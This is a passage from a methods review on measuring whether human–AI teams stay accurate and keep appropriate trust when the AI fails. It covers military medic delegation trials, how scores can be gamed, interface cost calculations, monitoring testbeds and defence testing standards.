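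Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and judged that their framework applied to 39. All 39 led to conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only seven gave participants enough information in every condition. Another three did so in some conditions, 25 did so in none, and four reported too little detail to tell. These figures may not describe current research, because the experiments date from 2018 to 2021. The coding also involved some judgement. Two of the researchers divided the experiments between them and discussed the difficult ones.

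Benk and Sokol agree with Hullman and colleagues, whom they cite, that researchers often leave decision problems underspecified, but they disagree about the remedy. Hullman and colleagues want researchers to either specify the problem fully or treat the research as descriptive. Benk and Sokol reply that this rules out the settings of most interest, where the hard part is working out what the problem is. Hullman and colleagues use the statistician Leonard Savage's theory to define good decisions, but Benk and Sokol point out that Savage himself thought it ridiculous to apply the theory to large-world problems.

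Hullman and colleagues make the stronger case about what an experiment can prove, since researchers can't fairly blame people for failing to use information they never received. A randomised experiment can still show that access to an AI changes accuracy, even if participants didn't know enough to make the best possible decisions. Missing information can therefore invalidate a claim of over-reliance without invalidating a measure of functional resilience.

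Benk and Sokol show that a calibration score cannot assess some decisions, but they present no new data on how common such decisions are. They suggest examining whether people chose a suitable strategy and understood their goals, but do not propose a replacement score. They also concede that many people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's decision a success.

Many jobs include both decisions with a checkable answer and decisions that depend partly on values, and an evaluator can sometimes separate them. For example, a biopsy can usually show whether a suspicious area on a scan is cancer, but whether to recall a frail patient for unpleasant tests also depends on what she values. The evaluator can score reliance on the first question and describe how the radiologist and patient approached the second, without combining them into one number.

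### Military medics and delegation

Military triage is an extreme case because medics may have to choose between patients when no choice is clearly correct. In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials at Colchester and Brize Norton using methods from In the Moment, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Dstl describes the trials in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*.

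The researchers recorded medics' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. These priorities included whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or the victim first, and whether they would favour someone from a similar military background. The medics then reviewed decisions by another "medic", whose priorities either matched or conflicted with their own, and decided whether they trusted it enough to delegate to it. The other medic was an AI, but participants learned this only after the exercise.

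Dstl's account gives no results, but the design shows what evaluators can measure when accuracy is undefined. They can compare how often people delegate to an AI that shares their priorities with how often they delegate to one that doesn't:

Difference = delegation to aligned AI − delegation to misaligned AI

Suppose medics delegate to the aligned AI 70% of the time and to the misaligned one 40% of the time, a difference of 30 percentage points. With many more casualties, the figures might be 80% and 70%, a difference of 10. The medics now delegate more, but their choice depends much less on whether the AI shares their priorities. This may be reasonable if treating people quickly has become more important than the order of treatment, so the evaluator should also ask why the medics delegated.

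The difference measures reliance against the medic's own values, not against the best outcome for patients. A medic who unfairly favoured soldiers from his own army would score well by delegating to an AI with the same bias. Participants also didn't know that the other medic was an AI, so their choices may not show how they would treat one they knew was an AI.

Evaluators can test the AI separately, even without correct answers. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) labels each choice in its triage scenarios for attributes such as risk aversion, and counts an AI's choice as right if it fits the priorities the AI was told to adopt. In an *ALIGN* (2025) example, an AI told to give weight to moral merit treats a person who tried to stop a thief before treating the thief. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) measures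 how much an AI's triage choices change after an attempt to align it, and how consistent they are. An AI is a poor candidate for delegation if it follows its assigned priorities inconsistently, whatever those priorities are.

### Human judgements under load

If a person's own judgement is the reference point, the evaluator also has to check whether that judgement changes under stress. In *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, 31 undergraduates faced unavoidable moral choices in a driving simulator. They made more utilitarian choices (those that aim to minimise overall harm) when they had more time to take in the situation. An AI that copied their unhurried choices could therefore conflict with what they would do in a hurry.

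In *An investigation of supervised machine learning models for predicting drivers' ethical decisions*, Singh, Murzello and colleagues showed 204 people driving videos under varying time pressure and built models to predict their decisions. Before a trust test, an evaluator could compare people's judgements with and without a memory task to see whether mental load changes the judgements that will serve as the reference. Load doesn't affect every judgement. For example, drivers with extra material to remember may accept the same gaps in traffic at a junction and do worse on the memory task instead.

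If judgements shift under stress, it isn't obvious which should count. A driver's calmer choices may reflect her values better, but a medic might sensibly change his priorities when casualties arrive faster than he can treat them. Asking people afterwards which choice they stand by would help. If the calm and stressed judgements still differed, the evaluator could report the results against both.

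### Whether the result applies elsewhere

There is little direct evidence that robustness to one stressor predicts robustness to another. The most relevant comparison so far comes from Demir and colleagues' study of reconnaissance teams, in which the same teams faced two kinds of failure. Trust in the supposedly autonomous pilot was related to how well teams recovered from the pilot's errors, but not to how well they recovered from display failures. This suggests that a measure that helps explain recovery from one kind of failure may be useless for another, but it doesn't show whether teams that handled one well also handled the other well.

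Even failures of the same kind can affect people differently. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) examined how participants judged an AI that sometimes failed to detect people near railway tracks. Their ratings depended most on where the person was relative to the tracks, although they knew the AI could not process this information. They may have been judging how dangerous each miss was as well as how good the AI was at detection. An evaluator could therefore get a different trust score from the same number of misses by changing only the positions of the people the AI missed.

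A score may also not apply beyond the kind of people who were tested. ParaData, an archive of Britain's airborne forces, lists 16 Medical Regiment as a participant in the In the Moment trials, and its medics may delegate differently from civilian paramedics. Singh and colleagues recruited people aged 18 to 30 or 65 and over, which leaves out most middle-aged drivers. Results from either group might apply more widely, but researchers would have to test that.

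In the ChatBench data, workers responded to right and wrong advice in similar ways whether they used GPT-4o or the weaker Llama model, which is weak evidence that a score measured with one AI system applies to another. But no worker used both models, so the data can't show whether a person who copes well with one version of an AI will cope well with the next. An update might leave overall accuracy unchanged but move the errors to cases that users no longer check.

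An evaluator could fill these gaps by exposing the same people to two stressors and checking whether those who do well with one also do well with the other. A weak correlation from a short test is not evidence that robustness fails to carry over, because short tests can hide even a perfect relationship. Under the earlier assumptions, if the underlying abilities were identical, two scores based on five failures each would correlate at only about 0.17, compared with about 0.81 for scores based on 100 failures each. The evaluator should also vary the order of the stressors, since what people learn from the first may help them with the second.

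Most evaluators don't have the resources to test every combination of stressor, population and version, but they can test the most likely ones and repeat part of the test after a major update. Hullman and colleagues call extrapolation from a controlled experiment to the real world a "leap of faith". That extrapolation is easier to justify when the test uses the people, failures and working conditions that the organisation expects.

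### How the score can be gamed

Someone who wants a better resilience score can get one by discouraging people from using the AI. Imagine that a developer adds an alarming warning to every piece of advice, and staff start to ignore most of it:

| | Accuracy with working AI | Accuracy with failing AI | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 88% | 66% | 75% |
| After the warning | 76% | 74% | 97% |

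The warning raises the team's accuracy by 8 points when the AI fails but lowers it by 12 when the AI works. If both situations involve the same number of cases per day, the warning improves overall accuracy only if the AI is failing more than 60% of the time. The share of performance that survives the failure still rises from 75% to 97%, partly because the warning lowers the baseline, which is the team's accuracy with the working AI. The evaluator should therefore always report that baseline alongside the share.

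An interface that frightens people into low trust can also improve a calibration score if the AI's performance declines in every session, because their low trust may then look like better judgment. This is another reason to include sessions in which the AI keeps working. A developer who wants trust to persist has the opposite incentive, and could add friendly apologies that keep trust high whether or not the AI deserves it.

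Participants also respond to incentives, even if they don't intend to game the test. If they earn a fixed fee for finishing, accepting every suggestion saves them time without reducing their pay. An evaluator who scores them on accuracy may then mistake a sensible response to the pay for over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues applied their framework to 39 experiments, of which 14 used flat pay throughout and only seven used the same rule to reward participants and to analyse their decisions. Paying participants by the rule used to score them removes this conflict, provided they understand the rule.

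It is harder to prevent a developer from preparing users for the specific failures in the test. Staff might learn that the software misses faint calcifications and check for those, but remain unprepared for other failures. An independent evaluator can make this preparation less useful by keeping some types of failure secret until the test and replacing them once staff have seen them.

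## Setting a pass standard and reporting the result

Once an evaluator has a defensible score, someone still has to decide whether to deploy the AI, restrict it to certain cases, or redesign it. That decision depends on the score, how often the AI will fail in use, and how serious those failures will be.

### Choosing between two interfaces

Suppose a hospital can present its software's suggestions in two ways. Interface A shows the suggestion together with the scan, while Interface B shows it only after the radiologist has entered her own reading. The hospital wants to protect the accuracy of final readings, so "robust" here means functionally resilient. The table gives the share of readings that are correct:

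| | Software is right | Software is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 75% | 60% |
| Interface A | 91% | 30% |
| Interface B | 87% | 50% |

Interface A helps more than Interface B when the software is right (16 points, compared with 12) but does more damage when it is wrong (30 points, compared with 10).

A single combined score can favour either A or B. If we average the two columns, B scores higher, by 68.5% to 60.5%. If we count all the readings in a trial where the software is wrong 5% of the time, A scores higher, by 88% to 85%. The simple average is the result we would get if the software failed half the time, and both scores count every error as equally serious. Liu's FR and CP⁻ would favour B however rarely the software failed, and a developer could raise either of those two measures by discouraging people from using the AI.

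It is better to state the weights openly:

Net benefit = (1 − f) × gain − f × k × loss

Here, f is how often the software is wrong, and k is the cost of an error that wrong advice causes, relative to the cost of an error that right advice prevents. If good suggestions mostly spare patients an unnecessary recall and bad ones mostly lead to missed cancers, the hospital might set k at 5. With software that is wrong on 10% of scans, the net benefit per 100 scans is:

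| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| All errors cost the same (k = 1) | 11.4 | 9.8 |
| Errors from wrong advice cost five times as much (k = 5) | −0.6 | 5.8 |

At the higher cost, Interface A is slightly worse than having no software, although it makes the radiologists more accurate overall.

The choice reverses at the failure rate where the two net benefits are equal:

Reversal point = extra gain ÷ (extra gain + k × extra loss)

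Compared with Interface B, Interface A has an extra gain of 4 points and an extra loss of 20. The reversal point is therefore 16.7% if all errors are equally serious (4 ÷ 24) and 3.8% if k is 5 (4 ÷ 104). When k is 5, Interface B also stops being worthwhile once the software is wrong on more than 19.4% of scans (12 ÷ 62), so the hospital should use A below 3.8%, B between 3.8% and 19.4%, and neither above 19.4%.

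These limits are less precise than they look. If we measured each interface's accuracy on 100 cases with wrong suggestions, the 20-point difference between the interfaces would have a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 33 points. With k at 5, the reversal point could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, even if we knew the gains exactly. Like the earlier calculations, this one assumes that people's habits stay fixed.

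### Deploy, restrict or redesign

An organisation should set its limits before it sees the results and require the AI to meet each one separately, so that a large benefit can't offset a serious harm. For example, the hospital might require that the net benefit be positive at the highest failure rate it considers plausible, and that wrong suggestions lower accuracy by no more than 15 points compared with working without the software.

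Interface A fails the 15-point limit. Interface B's measured loss of 10 points is within it, but a comparison of two separate groups with 100 wrong suggestions each would not show that B passes, because the confidence interval would run from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 24. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 750 wrong suggestions per group. The hospital would probably need fewer if it compared each radiologist's final readings with her own first readings.

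An inconclusive result like this supports a limited trial rather than full deployment, with a second radiologist reading every scan. If the harm is concentrated in cases that staff can identify in advance, such as dense tissue, the hospital can restrict the software to other scans. Redesign makes more sense when people had the information to spot the errors but didn't use it, as with the radiologist who made poor use of her software's confidence display. If neither restriction nor redesign would bring the harm within the limits, the hospital shouldn't deploy the software.

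Limits on trust need more care, because whether trust should fall depends on what robustness means. For trust persistence, an evaluator can set the largest acceptable fall in trust while the AI's performance stays the same. For calibration robustness, trust should fall when the AI gets worse, so the evaluator needs to set both a smallest and a largest acceptable fall.

### What to report

A reader can't interpret a claim that a team is "robust" without knowing what the evaluator tested and how. The table sets out a minimum report, filled in for a hypothetical test of Interface B in which the software went from being wrong on 5% of scans to being wrong on half of them:

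| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning of robustness | Functional resilience; the test did not measure trust |
| Protected task | Deciding whether to recall a patient after a mammogram |
| Baseline | Radiologists reading the same scans without software: 74% correct on the normal set and 68% on the stressed set |
| Stressor | Software that misses faint calcifications, with no warning to the radiologists |
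| Observation period | One session, with 200 scans after the change, shared among 20 radiologists |
| Normal result | 85% correct |
| Stressed result | 69% correct overall, and 50% when the software was wrong |
| Uncertainty | 100 wrong suggestions after the change; 95% confidence interval for accuracy on these, 40% to 60% |

How bad the result looks depends on the baseline. The radiologists' accuracy fell from 85% to 69% under stress, but 69% is about what they would have scored without the software. That figure is an average, and their accuracy was lower on scans where the software was wrong, so the report needs both stressed results.

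The report should also list what the evaluator could not measure, such as whether radiologists would have adapted after several weeks. NIST's *Measure*, part of the US standards institute's guidance on managing AI risks, advises organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure.

### A framework for readiness

Min Hun Lee of Singapore Management University has proposed a broader set of measures for the period when people are learning to work with an AI. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, groups them into four families. Applied to the radiologist from the earlier example, who read 100 scans with software that was right on 82, they give these results:

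| Family | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | What happened? | She was 16 points more accurate than alone and one point less accurate than the AI. She got nine scans wrong that either she or the AI had initially got right. |
| Reliance and interaction | How did she use the AI? | Her final reading matched 94% of right suggestions and 78% of wrong ones. |
| Safety and harm | What went wrong? | She changed four correct readings to wrong ones. |
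| Learning and readiness | What changed over time? | One session can't show this. |

The safety family also includes near misses and how often people refer cases to someone else. The learning family covers whether good habits last between sessions and carry over to a new version of the AI.

Lee matches poor results with remedies, so the framework is useful for deciding what to do after a failed test. If people accept too much wrong advice, an organisation could train them on selected failures or require a second check before they accept high-risk advice. If the AI often leads people to abandon correct judgements, the organisation could give it less autonomy in those cases. If people miss good advice, they may need examples of where the AI does well.

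Adding the families into one readiness score would be a mistake because they overlap. By Lee's formulas, "changed-to-wrong" in the reliance family and "AI-harm" in the safety family count the same decisions. Both are shares of all cases, so they rise when the AI fails more often, even if people's behaviour stays the same. To use them in the interface comparison, an evaluator would have to calculate them separately for right and wrong advice.

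A more serious problem with the "calibration gap" is that overconfidence can improve the score. The gap is the average absolute difference between people's confidence in their own decisions (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). Someone who is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but her gap is 0.32 (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). If she claimed to be 100% certain every time, her gap would fall to 0.20. Evaluators should instead compare average confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence.

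Lee describes the framework as a starting point that needs validation in particular fields. Many of its measures come from earlier experiments, but Lee reports no test of the framework as a whole. It sets no pass mark and does not define when a user counts as "AI-ready". Because it relies on records of what people do, it can help assess functional resilience and appropriate reliance, but not trust.

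### Monitoring after deployment

A pass applies to the AI and staff that the evaluator tested, and both will change. One way to try to monitor calibration robustness over time is to track the gap between estimated trust and estimated trustworthiness continuously and respond whenever it exceeds the threshold, as the *CRiDiT* testbed does. This works only if both estimates are roughly right.

The testbed's first trial shows how a pass standard can go wrong. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, while researchers secretly introduced some flaws into its answers. The testbed initially set the chatbot's trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying model's score on the general benchmark MMLU. Participants' estimated trust began at 0.66 on average, so the testbed labelled all 15 as under-trusting before they had seen any answers. The gap between estimated trust and trustworthiness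 exceeded the threshold at 103 of the 144 recorded steps.

A wrong estimate of trustworthiness can do harm. Suppose the chatbot's true trustworthiness on a legal task is 0.55 and a lawyer's trust in it is 0.66, which is 0.11 too high. If the testbed still rates the chatbot at 0.925, it calculates a gap of about −0.27 and reports that she can rely on the system, when she should trust it less.

The trust estimate is also likely to contain errors, because about 85% of its weight comes from whether the person accepts the AI's answers. Acceptance measures reliance, which can rise under pressure when trust does not. A hurried clerk who accepts answers she doubts might get a warning about over-trust. She would learn nothing new from it and might start ignoring later warnings.

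Choosing the threshold was also difficult, because a stricter threshold doesn't guarantee closer supervision. The researchers made it strictest for legal tasks, at 0.06, and loosest for hiring, at 0.08, because they considered legal errors riskier. But legal sessions triggered a response at only 64% of steps, compared with 69% for hiring and 82% for finance, because the gaps in the legal sessions were smaller.

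A shrinking gap between trust and trustworthiness may not mean that people have become more careful. When participants seemed to over-trust the chatbot, correcting its answers narrowed the gap in all six cases. But the researchers counted each correction as evidence in the chatbot's favour, which raised its estimated trustworthiness. Participants' trust actually rose in three of the six cases. Written warnings alone left estimated trust unchanged at 21 of 26 over-trust steps. The trial was small and the researchers chose when to intervene, so it is better evidence about the testbed than about how people respond to such interventions.

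The researchers propose starting from evidence about the actual task, or giving no calibration status until there is enough evidence. A simpler safeguard is to check a random sample of the AI's output. If a hospital checked 200 scans and found 20 errors, the failure rate would probably be between 6% and 15%. That range is within the interface example's limits of 3.8% and 19.4% when k is 5, so the hospital should keep using Interface B.

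When correct answers arrive late, Lee suggests tracking substitutes, such as how often people disagree with the AI or refer cases to someone else. A change in these rates is a good reason to investigate, but it may only mean that staff are busier.

### What defence testers do

The Patriot missile system shows the danger of testing too little of a system's real use. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) describe its record from the perspective of US defence testing. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. The operators had the time and ability to examine the tracks and stop the engagements, but they had been taught to trust the system rather than question unusual reports.

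These operators might have scored well on trust persistence, but their trust was poorly calibrated because the system's success against missiles was weak evidence of whether it could recognise friendly aircraft.

The tests before the war included a few attempts to intercept aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. The war involved tens of thousands of friendly sorties, many with features that the tests had not included. If the system misidentified one friendly flight in 10,000, for example, a test with 500 flights would have about a 5% chance of including at least one such error. More tests of the same kind would have been more likely to reveal rare errors, but not errors caused by conditions that the tests left out. Razin and Alexander say that many factors contributed to the deaths, and that removing any one of them would have prevented the deaths.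 They argue that studying over-trust and how to calibrate trust better through training and interface design might have mitigated the failure.

They recommend combining questionnaires with behavioural or physiological measures, testing systems with their operators for long enough for trust to develop, and reassessing both after deployment. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) similarly advises the Pentagon to treat testing as a process rather than a single event. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) also recommends continual testing, including in harsh and uncertain conditions.

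*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that few US military research programmes on AI or autonomy directly studied trust in human-machine teams. In 2023, the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods of an Army laboratory working for the centre. The laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, which ranged from a table-top war game to live firing with an armed drone and a four-legged robot.

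The researchers used questionnaires, group discussions, body cameras and audio recorders, and some spent a month with soldiers before, during and after an exercise. They also built mistakes from the war game and field exercises into a virtual environment, where they measured soldiers' trust, reliance and performance. Reusing those mistakes is a good way to choose realistic stressors. At the live drone event, which ended when all three drones had broken, they divided soldiers into three groups that had different levels of success with the drone. This makes it possible to examine whether trust follows performance.

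The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because existing ones did not cover the risks of using weapons in battle. Its items asked, for example, whether soldiers would prefer an AI or a human comrade for particular tasks. The items did not group together as the researchers expected, and they concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly. They attribute this partly to items that were confusing or asked two things at once. They were still analysing the data at publication and give no pass mark, so for now the programme is a better guide to collecting evidence than to judging it.

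### Official standards

No official numerical threshold for trust under stress appears to exist. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) says testing calibrated trust and human-machine teaming is critical to avoiding costly rework. But the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) says its measures of human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature". The guidebook is not a directive, and it excludes decision aids that do not act physically, such as software that only gives advice.

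Anyone testing a US military system should also consult the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which gives formal procedures for operational and live-fire testing. Medical and aviation regulators, the European Union and international standards bodies may have their own relevant requirements.

Razin and Alexander cite research suggesting that people may not begin to trust a system that performs below about 70% to 85%, depending on the task. That range describes when people start to trust a system, so it can't serve as a pass mark for whether their trust is deserved. Organisations therefore have to set their own limits, and should publish the failure rates and costs they assumed so that others can challenge them.
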